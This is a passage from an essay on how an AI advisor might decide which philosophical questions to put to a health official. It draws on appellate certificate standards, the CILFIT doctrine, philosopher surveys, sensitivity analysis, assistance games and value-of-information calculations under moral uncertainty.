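Judges who agree on the wording of the test may still apply it very differently. In the petition for Supreme Court review, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund has published, Buck's lawyers counted death penalty cases from the previous five years in three circuits. In the Fifth Circuit, both the district court and the appeals court had refused a certificate on every claim in 59 percent of the cases. The figure was 6.25 percent in the Eleventh Circuit and zero in the Fourth.

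One party to a lawsuit compiled this count from the cases it could find electronically. Since 6.25 percent is one in sixteen, the Eleventh Circuit's figure may rest on very few cases, and the prisoners in the three regions may have had claims of different strength. Still, a gap between 59 percent and zero is large enough to suggest that the judges differed too. The gap does not show which judges were right, since the Fifth Circuit may have refused certificates for debatable claims and the Fourth may have granted them for claims that were not debatable.

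Developers who told two AI systems to raise every question on which reasonable people could disagree might see a similar gap. That instruction can cover almost any question if one has enough imagination, or very few if one pictures only people who think like oneself.

### Disagreement that has already happened

Judges can rely less on imagined disagreement if they look for actual disagreement. Justice Sotomayor proposed looking for it within a single panel of judges, in her dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Shockley v. Vandergriff* (Sotomayor, 2025). Lance Shockley had asked an appeal court for a certificate allowing his appeal to proceed. One judge voted to grant it and two voted against, so the appeal ended. In four other circuits, the single vote would have been enough. Sotomayor argued that when a judge thinks a claim is strong enough to proceed, that suggests reasonable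 minds could differ. The two judges in the majority had in effect treated their colleague's view as unreasonable.

A developer could copy this arrangement by having several reviewers look at each question and keeping any question that even one of them considers open. The reviewers would still have to weigh the possible answers, but one reviewer's blind spot would not be enough to close a question. Adding reviewers also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags a settled question as open 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one of three reviewers will flag it about 14 percent of the time, and at least one of twenty will flag it about 64 percent of the time. But the errors of copies of one language model are far from independent, so asking twenty copies may reveal little more than asking one.

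In a pending case about disagreement between whole courts, Corey Berry wants to appeal on a point that Eleventh Circuit precedent decides against him but another circuit has decided the other way. According to his lawyers' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Dopico, Adler and Bergmann, 2026), the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits refuse a certificate in this situation, while the Ninth and Tenth grant one. The justices agreed to hear the case in October 2026 (Supreme Court of the United States, *Order List*, 2026).

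Tutt (2026), the lawyer for six former federal judges who support Berry, argues in *Brief of Amici Curiae Former Federal Judges Supporting Petitioner* that a judge does not have to agree with the other court to see that the point is debatable: "The judge need only recognize that the disagreement exists." This is probably the clearest statement of how to recognize an open question without resolving it. The former judges allow exceptions, such as when a conflict between courts is illusory or later rulings have ended it. To rule these out, a judge must read the decisions and understand what each court was deciding, but she still doesn't have to choose between them.

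Tutt also distinguishes following an answer from believing it is settled. A judge in the Eleventh Circuit must apply that circuit's precedent, and can do so faithfully while recognizing that other judges reasonably reject it. An AI system may be in the same position. If the ministry has always ignored insects when estimating the cost of a spraying programme, the system may have to leave them out too. It can still tell the official that this assumption is open to dispute, which it would not do if it mistook its instructions for settled philosophy.

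### When the law is too clear to refer

The European rule starts from the opposite default. A national court whose decisions nobody can appeal must refer questions about the meaning of EU law to the EU's highest court, the European Court of Justice, so that courts in different member states interpret that law the same way. In 1981, in a case involving a company called CILFIT, Italy's Court of Cassation asked whether this duty applied to every such question or only after the national court had found "a reasonable interpretative doubt". An Advocate General, who advises the European Court's judges, described both readings in an opinion the Court published. Under the first, national courts must refer a question without considering whether it has more than one possible answer. Under the second, they may examine questions first and answer those that raise no doubt themselves.

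The judges allowed the preliminary examination but tried to limit it. Under the *CILFIT test* of 1982, a final national court must refer a question unless it is irrelevant to the case, the Court of Justice has already answered it, or the correct application of EU law is so obvious that it leaves no scope for reasonable doubt. Only the last exception resembles a judgement of openness. *Srl CILFIT v Ministero Della Sanita*, a summary of the ruling, adds that courts must consider the special difficulties of interpreting EU law and the risk that courts in different countries will diverge. A national judge must also be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to the courts of the other member states and to the Court of Justice.

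A European judge who is certain of her own reading, but expects judges elsewhere to read the text differently, has to refer the question. This is a sensible protection against overconfidence because it makes her ask how the question looks to others, which she may be able to learn from what they have written. If nobody has written about the provision yet, she can predict their views only by working through the arguments they would use.

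Critics have long doubted that the exception is workable, because a court has to interpret a law before it can find it clear. In a 2021 judgment, the Court of Justice repeated that judges must read every provision in its context and in the light of EU law as a whole, with regard to its aims and to how the law has developed. A judge who has done all this has done much of the work that the Court of Justice would do. Michal Bobek, the Advocate General in that case, began his opinion by suggesting that CILFIT, whose exceptions make a dependable exam question, has always been more popular with law students than with national courts.

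The criticism is sound, but it applies more to finding that there is no doubt than to finding doubt. A judge who sees within ten minutes that a tax directive has two plausible readings can stop and refer the question. Only a judge who wants to keep the case must go on to interpret the directive and show that one of the readings fails. Thomas and Roberts were arguing over this difference.

### Giving reasons for not asking

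Bobek invited the Court of Justice to revise the test, and it declined. It did make two visible changes, according to Millet's *Cilfit still fits* (2022). It slightly altered how national courts should assess whether the law is clear, and it required them to give reasons when they do not refer. Those reasons must show that one of the three exceptions applies, as the European Court of Justice's *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (2021) explains. *The CILFIT Criteria Clarified and Extended for National Courts of Last Resort*, a commentary, treats this as a way to contain the discretion of national courts.

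An AI system could keep the same kind of record. For each question it dropped, it would note whether the question made no difference, the official had already answered it, or the answer was obvious. The record would not improve the system's judgements, but someone at the ministry who found the insects listed as "obvious" could object without reading the system's reasoning on everything else. The record also goes some way towards respecting the official's right to decide, because she can reopen a question that the system had closed for her.

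Such checks matter because courts sometimes misjudge whether a point of law is clear. ClientEarth's *Court of Justice of the EU condemns French court* reports that the European Commission sued France after the country's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, decided a point of EU law without referring it to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice found that there was reasonable doubt about the point and that France had breached its duty to refer it. The error came to light because the Commission, an outside body, had the power and the motive to pursue it.

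### What a survey of philosophers can show

Philosophers have a large survey of their own opinions, the PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers first ran in 2009. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that the first round put 30 questions to 931 philosophers from 99 departments. According to their online summary, *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, the second round covered 100 questions and 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world.

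A system can use results like these much as the former judges would use a conflict between circuits. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of the 1,785 accepted one answer to a question and 40 percent accepted another. To call that question closed, the system would have to hold that about 700 trained philosophers were unreasonable, not just mistaken. The system can far more easily conclude that the question is open, and it needs no opinion on the answer. Disagreement may also be a sign that a question is important, but that is a separate inference.

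The survey is less useful for estimating how likely each answer is. An answer accepted by 40 percent of philosophers is not necessarily 40 percent likely to be true. Philosophers read the same books and teach one another, so 700 of them do not provide 700 independent judgements. It is also unclear whose opinions should count most. If nine in ten philosophers dismissed the moral claims of insects while specialists in animal minds divided evenly, the specialists might know something the others don't, or they might have chosen the subject because they already cared about animals. Deciding between these explanations takes some knowledge of the arguments, which the system was trying to do without.

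Agreement among philosophers is weaker evidence that a question is closed than disagreement is that it is open. A system that closes a question because nearly all philosophers accept one answer relies on their judgment, and they may share a blind spot. A survey of educated Athenians in the fourth century BC would probably have found very little disagreement about whether slavery was permissible. The 2020 survey had a broader target population than the first and tracked how opinions had changed since 2009. This helps a little, since an answer that loses support over a decade was presumably less secure than it seemed. But everybody in the survey belongs to the same period and works in English, so any assumption they all share would look settled.

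Another limit is that the survey covers familiar philosophical questions, while a question embedded in a decision rarely takes a familiar form. The Point's *Where the Light Is Better*, a critical essay on the survey, opens with the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp, though he dropped them elsewhere, because the light is better there. A poll on whether insects are conscious would not show how philosophers weigh a very large number of mosquitoes against 100 infants. The system would have to judge whether the two questions are close enough for the poll's result to apply to both, and a careless match could make an open question look closed.

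The essay also points out that the survey's main stated aim is sociological. Bourget and Chalmers set out to learn what philosophers believe, not what one can reasonably believe. The two are easier to connect in American courts, because the government appoints judges and most people assume that a sitting judge is a reasonable jurist. A post in a philosophy department is a less reliable sign of being reasonable, since some philosophers hold views that almost all their colleagues find absurd, and some people without a post have good arguments. The system therefore needs a standard of good reasoning to decide which dissenters count. That standard is also part of philosophy, but it is much more general than an answer about insects, and the system can use the same one for every question on its list.

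### Precedent and a higher court

The legal cases moderately support the idea that recognizing a question as open is easier than resolving it. They suggest that people can often recognize an open question by finding a real disagreement and understanding what it is about. They also suggest that the difference in difficulty is smallest for questions that look closed, which are the ones the system will drop without asking anyone.

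But judges have two advantages that a system dealing with philosophy lacks. The first is precedent. Most closed legal questions were closed by a court with the authority to do so, and a judge can look up the decision. No philosopher has such authority. The health official could create something like a precedent by ruling that the ministry will not count insects, and the system could then stop asking her about them. This works well if the system defers because the decision belongs to her. But if it defers for the sake of accuracy, it would stop raising a question that is as open as it was before her ruling.

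Their other advantage is that a higher court can answer the question. When an Italian court refers a question, the Court of Justice settles the law for every member state, so it makes sense to refer every question that is really in doubt. The official can settle only what her ministry does. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether death harms the person who dies, and she is unlikely to make that question less open by studying it for an afternoon.

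A test of openness will therefore shorten a list of philosophical questions much less than a list of legal ones. All four questions in the health budget pass, since a system can find serious writers on both sides of each without taking a side itself. The test removes only assumptions that hardly anyone disputes, so it leaves many questions that have no effect on which programme the ministry should choose.

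## Testing whether the answer would change the decision

An unresolved philosophical question may not affect a decision. Philosophers disagree about whether numbers exist, but no answer would move money from spraying to heart care. A system can find such questions by *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing one input to a calculation and checking whether the result changes. People mostly use it on uncertain facts, such as costs. To use it on a philosophical question, the system lists the plausible answers, works out the best option under each, and drops the question if the best option is always the same.

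Once the list is complete, the test needs only conditional answers, such as "If years of life are what count, spraying is better". The system doesn't need a credence in any of the live answers. The objection to deferral is probably weakest at this step of the filter.

An answer can greatly change how good the options look without changing which is best. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Ask2Decide, its benchmark of whether AI agents ask for the facts their plans depend on. In one task, an agent plans a blend of candy from records that contain some wrong prices. The best achievable profit is $2,800, but it would appear to be $3,250 with the recorded price of glucose syrup and $5,110 with the recorded price of maltose. Correcting the maltose price changes the best blend, but correcting the glucose price does not, so the agent gains nothing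 by asking about glucose.

### Lives, years and the discount rate

In the health budget, whether to count lives or years stays on the list because the answer changes the decision. Spraying saves 7,000 years of life to heart care's 3,000, but heart care saves 150 lives to spraying's 100.

It is less clear whether discounting would change the decision. Suppose the official counts years. A discount rate of 3 percent divides the value of a year of life by 1.03 for every year until it arrives, so an infant's seventieth extra year counts as about an eighth of a year. Each infant's 70 years shrink to about 29, and each heart patient's 20 years to about 15. Spraying still saves more, about 2,912 discounted years to 2,232. Discounting reduces the infants' total by a larger proportion because so many of their years are far in the future, but the order reverses only at rates above about 5.4 percent.

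The system can therefore drop the question only if no discount rate above 5.4 percent is plausible. To judge that, it has to consider the reasons for discounting. One is that people may die before the benefit arrives, but that is a matter of fact, and the figure of 70 years already allows for it. Another is that invested money grows, though people dispute whether this affects the value of a year of life. A third is that later benefits matter less simply because they are later, which many philosophers reject. A system that rules out 6 percent takes a position on these arguments.

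This is a partial answer of the kind the objection's fourth premise describes, but a small one. The system needs to establish only that the right rate is below 5.4 percent, and someone undecided between 0 and 4 percent already knows that. If the order had reversed at 3.1 percent, the system would have needed a much more precise answer. So how much philosophy the test requires depends on the figures, and the system can calculate the reversal point before doing any of it.

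The question about infants needs one more step, because a philosopher can hold that death is a smaller loss to an infant without saying how much smaller. The system can again look for the reversal point. Without discounting, heart care wins only if a year lost by an infant counts for less than three sevenths, or about 0.43, of a year lost by a heart patient. At a weight of one half, spraying leads by 3,500 to 3,000.

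### Questions that matter only together

A system that tested these questions one at a time might drop two of them, because spraying stays ahead after either discounting at 3 percent or halving the weight of the infants' years. But an official who accepts both adjustments should choose heart care, since together they reduce spraying to about 1,456 while heart care stays at about 2,232.

| Discount rate | Spraying, infants' years at full weight | Spraying, infants' years at half weight | Heart care |
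|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7,000 | 3,500 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 5,017 | 2,508 | 2,707 |
| 3% | 2,912 | 1,456 | 2,232 |
| 5% | 1,934 | 967 | 1,869 |
| 7% | 1,416 | 708 | 1,589 |

With the infants' years at half weight, the order reverses at a discount rate of only about 0.65 percent. The system could defend dropping the question about discounting when the reversal point was 5.4 percent, but hardly at 0.65 percent.

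The discount rate also affects how much insect deaths must count to reverse the ranking. Suppose spraying kills a billion mosquitoes. Without discounting, the ranking reverses if each death counts as much as the loss of about two minutes of human life. At a 3 percent discount rate, spraying's lead is smaller, so about 20 seconds is enough.

The result also depends on where the system starts. If it starts by assuming that all lives count equally, heart care comes out ahead at every discount rate. Giving the infants half weight widens the gap to 150 against 50, and counting the mosquitoes' deaths as bad also widens it. The system would then keep one question, whether to count lives or years, and drop the other three. If the official answered that she counts years, the system would have to bring all three back.

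Tang and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary planning problems, where they could measure it exactly. They define the *regret* of not knowing a fact as the largest loss the safest plan can still lead to, on a scale from 0 to 1. The safest plan is the one that does best in its worse case, with the fact either true or false. A regret of 0 means one plan is best either way. They calculate regret first for an agent that knows only its records, then for one that also knows every other hidden fact. In a task about shared rides, the regret of not knowing a rule that no ride may last more than 25 minutes rises from 0 in the first calculation to 0.141 in the second. The regret of not knowing one vehicle's deadline falls from 0.353 to 0.007.

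Even the two measures together can miss a question that matters. Suppose the official counts lives equally, discounts at 3 percent and gives infants half weight, while the system by default counts years in full. If the system asks about infants first, her answer changes nothing because spraying still ranks first. Her answer also changes nothing if the system asks last, because she has already told it that she counts lives. But if the system has learned only her discount rate, her answer about infants decides which programme ranks first.

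The cautious solution is to try every combination of plausible answers and drop a question only if its answer never changes the winning option. A computer can do this quickly for a budget that reduces to a few sums, even with twenty questions and a million combinations. But this test removes very few questions. In the health budget it removes none, because the answer to each of the four questions changes the winning option under some combination of answers to the others.

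The system could shorten the list again by ignoring combinations that nobody could reasonably hold. However, two answers can each be reasonable without being reasonable together. Some people give an infant's lost years less weight because the infant is only weakly connected to its adult self, and they might also discount the future because everyone's connection to their later self fades with time. Anyone who made both adjustments for these reasons might be counting one reason twice. To decide whether someone could reasonably combine a 3 percent discount rate with half weight for an infant's lost years, the system has to examine the arguments behind both answers, which it did not have to do when it tested each answer separately.

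Current agents are not good at this kind of selection even when no philosophy is involved. Tang and colleagues paired facts that change the best plan with "twins", which have the same form and sound just as important but leave the best plan unchanged. Across 43 tasks, four leading language models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the twins. The models' first plans were impossible to carry out on 5 to 28 percent of tasks when they had every fact from the start, and on 58 to 98 percent when they had to ask. A filter may do better because it starts from a list and can test each item, whereas these agents had to guess what was missing from their records. But the results show that the models don't reliably run such a test on their own.

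### Agreement without shared principles

The health budget may be an unusually hard case. In many decisions, people who disagree about principles still agree about what to do, and the test would then remove most of the philosophical questions. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, lectures on law in divided societies, calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on a result and a modest explanation of it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. Some want to protect endangered species because they believe they have duties to nature, others because species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. A system that advises on a law to protect species may not need to ask which of them is right.

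The best-known example is the commission the US Congress set up in the 1970s to write ethical rules for research on human subjects. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked on its staff, observed that its eleven members usually agreed even on detailed recommendations. *The Value of Consensus* (Benjamin, 1995) quotes his remark that they "could not agree why they agreed". When they explained their reasons, the Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones.

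A filter can use such agreement to run the sensitivity test with little work. If the system can see what thoughtful Catholics have concluded about research on prisoners, it does not have to work out what Catholic doctrine implies. Similarly, a judge can recognize a conflict between courts without deciding the point of law. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) applies Sunstein's idea to the problem of aligning AI with people who hold different values.

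The commission's members agreed on more than Toulmin's remark suggests. Albert Jonsen, a member, recalls in *The Birth of the Belmont Report* that they also stated three shared principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. They did not say how to balance these, although Jonsen thinks respect for persons clearly had priority. The experience led him and Toulmin to write a book defending *casuistry*, which is reasoning by analogy from settled cases to new ones. In a 2004 interview recorded by HHS, the US health department, Toulmin said the commissioners had not thought enough about how to balance the principles. He also credited Aristotle with seeing that small changes in context can radically alter which considerations prevail.

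The system can't assume that an agreement about one species extends to another. People who value species as sources of medicine and people who value them for their own sake will agree about protecting a plant that might cure cancer, but disagree about protecting a beetle of no conceivable use. The system can drop the question of why species matter for the plant, but it has to run the test again for the beetle.

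Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher who defends the use of principles in medical ethics, doubts that agreement on cases is enough on its own. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, he argues, much as Herman does, that people need prior values to see which features of a case matter. He adds that casuists have no method for preventing a biased line of cases, and that casuistry declined after 1650 because rival casuists could easily justify opposite conclusions. This argument is strong against casuistry as a complete method but weaker against a filter, which can use an agreement regardless of what produced it, as long as the people who agree hold the full range of live answers.

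People who share a prejudice may all agree and still be wrong. The seven members of the US Sentencing Commission could not agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness, so they based their guidelines mainly on average past sentences. Sunstein concedes that this may have built ignorance, confusion or prejudice into the guidelines.

People sometimes agree on a policy even though their answers to the philosophical question favor different ones. In the 1980s, a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing research on human embryos up to 14 days after fertilization. Benjamin treats this as a compromise between people who gave an embryo the same moral status as an adult and people who gave it much less. Neither group thought the 14-day limit was best, so a system would be wrong to take the recommendation as proof that the embryo's status makes no difference to policy.

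In other cases people agree only because the wording is vague. Benjamin describes a presidential commission on access to health care. Its staff wanted to assert a right to care, but most of the commissioners did not, so they settled on saying that society has an obligation to provide access. The philosopher Baruch Brody objected that the commission should instead have set out several theories of justice with the implications of each and asked society to choose, which amounts to giving conditional answers.

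Commissions can also search for a recommendation that all their members will accept. The health official has two programmes and money for one, so she has much less room to find common ground. Agreement is probably rarest in decisions like hers, where helping one group means not helping another.

### Considerations that arrive late

The sensitivity test covers only the questions on the list. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014) gives a reason to worry about the questions that were left off. A *crucial consideration* is an idea or argument that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct one's efforts, rather than just adjust it. Bostrom compares finding one to a hiker noticing that the compass needle has come loose, which makes all the careful refinements to the route worthless.

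A series of such considerations can point first one way and then the other, which Bostrom calls a *deliberation ladder*. A citizen plans to vote for the better candidate, then reflects that one vote almost never decides an election. But an election affects millions of people, so even a tiny chance of deciding it may make voting worthwhile. Then again, if the result is close, either about half the voters have chosen the worse candidate or the two are about equally good, so perhaps voters' judgement, including the citizen's own, is not worth much. Bostrom continues for several more steps and sees no reason to think the last one he reaches is final.

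The health budget could contain a consideration like this. Suppose the official counts lives equally, and heart care comes out ahead under every answer on the system's list. Somebody then points out that the infants may grow up and have children, which few of the sixty-year-olds will do. If creating a life counts as much as saving one, spraying is the better choice once the infants have more than 50 children between them. The system's calculations were all correct, but it misjudged which questions mattered because it had left this one out.

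Bostrom also describes ideas that settle nothing by themselves but may be crucial in combination with another idea that nobody has found yet. A system that tested such an idea would find that it didn't change the decision and would drop it. The interaction problem is worse here than with discounting and infants, because the system cannot test a combination when one of the ideas is still unknown.

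It is debatable how much this should worry a health ministry. Bostrom thinks deliberation ladders are most likely for people who try to maximize total welfare over the very long term, about which they have little experience. Billions of people have pursued ordinary goals such as health and a decent career, and have learned what works. A ministry that wants to keep its citizens alive is much closer to the second group. But one of Bostrom's examples is about the present world. Insects might outweigh people in a utilitarian calculation because there are so many of them.

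An undiscovered consideration could favour either programme, so the possibility of one is a better reason for caution about the result than for keeping any particular question. Bostrom suggests avoiding hasty and irrevocable action, and changing one's estimates by less than a striking new argument seems to require. A system could follow this advice by telling the official that heart care is the better choice under every answer *it has considered*, and by keeping a record of the questions it dropped so that it can test them again when a new consideration appears.

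### Agents that learn what to ask

In AI designs based on *assistance games*, the assistant comes to ask only about what affects the plan, without anyone programming it to do so. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistance game as having two players, a person and an assistant, who act in the same environment and share a *reward function*, which scores outcomes. The assistant is initially uncertain what the function is, so it has to learn what the person wants while it helps, from the person's actions and answers to its questions.

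Older methods first learn what the person wants, often by sending queries on a fixed schedule, and only then act. During the learning stage, the system has no plan, so it cannot tell which uncertainties matter. In an assistance game, asking a question is one of the assistant's possible actions. Asking takes time that the assistant could spend helping, and it is useful only if at least one possible answer would change what the assistant does. An assistant that maximizes expected reward will therefore skip questions that cannot change its plan. Rohin Shah, who defended the corrigible route in the exchange with Dai, made this point with colleagues in 2020, and *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) cites their work for it.

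At that time the idea worked only in very small environments. *AssistanceZero* describes earlier experiments in which agents collected lemons or gemstones on small grids, with about ten or fewer possible reward settings. Its own environment has around 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) point out in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that finding the best strategy in an assistance game is still intractable in general, but they identify a class of games that an assistant can solve exactly because the person's first action reveals the goal.

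*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to language models. Its system, REVOIR, writes down several guesses about what the user wants and simulates the user's answer to a possible question. It asks the question only if acting on the answer should turn out better than acting at once, after subtracting a penalty for asking. On a test of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, against 44 percent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 points higher than a system that always asked.

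The researchers contrast this with choosing the question that most reduces uncertainty. A question can reduce uncertainty a great deal and still be irrelevant to the task. If the official counts lives equally, for instance, the system might learn a lot about her moral outlook by asking about infants, but heart care would be the better choice whatever she said.

REVOIR also asked less when users could easily correct it afterwards. That is sensible if the corrections are good, but the users in these tests were simulated. Tang and colleagues compared simulated users with 19 real people. After a wrong plan, the real people left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43 percent of replies, while the simulated users left it out in 7 percent. An official who sees that the system has chosen spraying may object without mentioning that she discounts the future, perhaps because she has never thought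 of discounting as a choice. By the time she objects, the ministry may also have spent the money.

Assistance games suit philosophical questions less well than household tasks because they assume the person already has an answer. The official may have no view about infants until someone asks her, and how the system asks may shape the view she forms. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers guarantees for preferences that change over time, but only if the assistant's actions don't affect the changes. It also proves that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well without that condition. The guarantees therefore don't cover Dai's worry that queries can corrupt the people who receive them.

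An assistant also cannot ask about possibilities that its model of the person leaves out. As *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out, the assistant in such a game assumes that a person has a utility function and is uncertain about *which* one. An official who believes that every patient has a claim to treatment, whatever the totals, may not rank outcomes by a utility function at all. She would then disagree with the system about the form of the calculation, and trying different numbers in it would not reveal that disagreement.

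## Measuring the stakes when moral theories disagree

All four questions in the health budget passed the sensitivity test, because the answer to each changes which programme is best under some combination of answers to the others. If the official has time for only one, the system should send the one whose answer would improve her decision most. Decision theorists measure that improvement with the value of information. The measure works well for questions of fact, but a moral question can put in doubt the scale on which people measure improvement.

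### The price of a forecast

The value of information is the expected value of choosing after learning the answer, minus the expected value of the best choice without knowing it. An expected value is an average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates this with an ice-cream seller called Jonny. He has 50 cones, makes $1 profit on each, and can reserve a stall at the beach for $10. He will sell all the cones if it is sunny and none if it rains, and he thinks sun and rain are equally likely. Without a forecast, reserving the stall earns him $40 or loses him $10, an average of $15, so he should reserve it. With a perfect forecast, he would reserve it only on a sunny day and his average would rise to $20, so the forecast is worth up to $5 to him.

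Jonny can work this out without knowing whether it will rain. He needs only a list of the possible answers, a probability for each, and the profit from each option under each answer. The whole $5 comes from the rainy case, since a forecast of sun would not change what he does. In symbols, the calculation is:

Value of information = Σ p(t) · max v(a, t) − max Σ p(t) · v(a, t)

Here *t* is a possible answer, *a* is an option, p(t) is the probability of the answer, and v(a, t) is the value of the option if that answer is correct. The sums run over the answers and the maxima over the options. The formula takes the expected value of choosing the best option for each answer and subtracts the expected value of the best single option for all of them. The result is never negative, though it leaves out the downsides of asking.

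Researchers use the formula to decide which facts to study. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* applies it to health policy and treats the result as an upper limit on what new information could be worth. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* says that in ecology the formula can identify the uncertainties that "matter most", which depends on the utility of the possible actions. In both fields, people decide how to value the outcomes before they start, just as Jonny takes for granted that a dollar earned in the sun is worth the same as a dollar lost in the rain.

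### Moral information

MacAskill and colleagues apply the same formula to moral questions. They use the term *moral information* for anything that ought to change a person's confidence in a fundamental moral claim, including arguments, experiences and intuitions. They measure value in *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, instead of dollars. By default, they advise someone who is unsure between moral theories to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, weighting each theory by her credence in it.

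In one of their examples, a foundation leader has $10 million to give. A malaria charity can provide one year of healthy human life for every $100, or 100,000 years in all. For the same $100, a campaign against caged egg farming can give 3,800 hens a year outside a cage, so the full grant would help 380 million hens. The leader is 99 percent sure that helping the hens has no value. She gives 1 percent credence to the view that each hen's better year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year, which would make the grant to the campaign worth 3.8 million human years. The expected value of funding the campaign is therefore 38,000 years, so the malaria charity is the better choice.

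If she could learn for certain whether the hens matter, there would be a 1 percent chance that she would switch and gain 3.7 million years. The answer is therefore worth an expected 37,000 years, which would cost $3.7 million to gain through the malaria charity. If she has to pay for the answer out of a fixed budget of $10 million, she should be willing to spend up to about $2.7 million on it.

Nobody can give her certainty about hens, so MacAskill and colleagues also calculate the value of imperfect information. Suppose she can find out what most philosophers think, and they are right about such matters 90 percent of the time. Learning their opinion is then worth about $2.3 million to her. If they are right 75 percent of the time, it is worth about $300,000. At 70 percent it is worth nothing, because the malaria charity would still be the better choice even if they favored the hens.

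This steep fall matters for deferral because a health official's moral judgement is also imperfect. To judge how much her answer is worth, the system has to estimate how reliable she is, and it will rarely get feedback to learn this from.

The example depends on invented credences, as MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge. It also depends on the stipulation that the leader takes a year of human life to be worth the same whether or not hens matter. This puts the two moral views on a common scale, without which she could not subtract the 100,000 years from the 3.8 million.

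### How many years equal one life

The health budget shows how much depends on that rate. Setting aside discounting, infants and insects, suppose the system gives credence 0.5 to the view that years of life are what count and 0.5 to the view that lives count equally. Spraying is better by 4,000 years on the life-years view, while heart care is better by 50 lives on the equal-lives view. The system cannot average these figures until it decides how many life-years on one view equal one life on the other.

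Suppose the rate is 40. Spraying is then worth 7,000 life-years if years count and 4,000 if lives do, an average of 5,500. Heart care is worth 3,000 or 6,000, an average of 4,500, so the system should choose spraying if it cannot ask. If it could first learn whether years or lives count, it would choose spraying for 7,000 or heart care for 6,000, an average of 6,500. The answer is therefore worth 1,000 life-years. The table repeats the calculation for two other rates, with all values in life-years.

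| Life-years per life | Spraying | Heart care | Best choice without the answer | Expected value with the answer | Worth of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | 2,250 | Spraying | 4,250 | 250 |
| 40 | 5,500 | 4,500 | Spraying | 6,500 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 8,500 | 9,000 | Heart care | 11,000 | 2,000 |

From the lowest rate to the highest, the value of the answer in life-years rises eightfold, and the best choice without the answer switches to heart care, although the facts and the credences stay the same. Measured in lives, the value falls instead, from 25 at the two lower rates to 20 at the highest.

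These figures assume that the official always answers correctly. At a rate of 40, her answer is worth 700 life-years if she is right 90 percent of the time and 100 if she is right 70 percent of the time. If she is right no more than two thirds of the time, her answer is worth nothing, because the system has no reason to switch from spraying, whatever she says.

Neither view contains the rate. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) begins with a similar, old problem in economics. Alice prefers coffee to tea, and Bob prefers beer to vodka. Economists can put numbers on each person's preferences, but each person's unit is arbitrary, so economists cannot tell from the numbers whether Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's.

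One way to fix the rate is to find a case where the two views agree on how good it is to save someone. If they agree about a sixty-year-old heart patient who will live another 20 years, one life equals 20 life-years. If they agree instead about an infant who will live another 70 years, one life equals 70 life-years. Someone who starts out counting years can come to count lives equally by raising the value of the older patients' lives to match the infants', or by lowering the value of the infants' lives to match the older patients'.

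MacAskill and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity in arguments for vegetarianism. A person who has given animals very little weight might come to believe that they matter as much as people. She could now think that animals matter far more than she had thought, in which case eating meat may be a grave wrong, or that people matter far less, in which case the wrong is as small as before. MacAskill and colleagues regard these as two different theories, and they think that deciding how much credence to give each is largely a matter of ordinary moral theorizing. If they are right, the system cannot set the exchange rate without doing some moral philosophy.

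According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, looking for agreement may work for theories that add up overlapping goods, but it offers no obvious way to compare utilitarianism with Kantian ethics. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can make such comparisons, and a few have advised people to act on the theory they find most likely. One objection is that this advice would let someone who is 49 percent confident that an animal species has moral standing inflict massive harm on it for a trivial human benefit. Following the advice would also leave a significance filter with little to measure, since the system could no longer compare the stakes on one theory with the stakes on another.

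### Giving each theory an equal say

Other philosophers have tried to set the rate with a formula that favours no theory. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as equally large on every theory. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to theories that sort almost all options into two classes. They imagine Sophie, who can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She is 99 percent confident in a version of utilitarianism that limits how good or bad an outcome can be, and gives the remaining 1 percent to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If she applies Lockhart's rule to all possible actions, one lie becomes as serious as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. Under the rule, she should then refuse to lie, even if her credence in the absolute theory were far lower than 1 percent.

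Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to equalize the *variance*, the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean, across theories. They argue that this *equal-variance normalization* is the most plausible way to give every theory an equal say. MacAskill and colleagues recommend it only for theories that have no real basis for comparison.

In the health budget, the programmes are worth 7,000 and 3,000 on the life-years view, so each is 2,000 from the mean. On the equal-lives view they are worth 100 and 150 lives, so each is 25 from the mean. The variances match when 25 lives equal 2,000 life-years, so one life counts as 80 life-years. Both programmes then tie with an expected value of 7,500. With only two options, this happens whenever two theories disagree and have the same credence, because the formula makes the gap between the options the same size on both theories.

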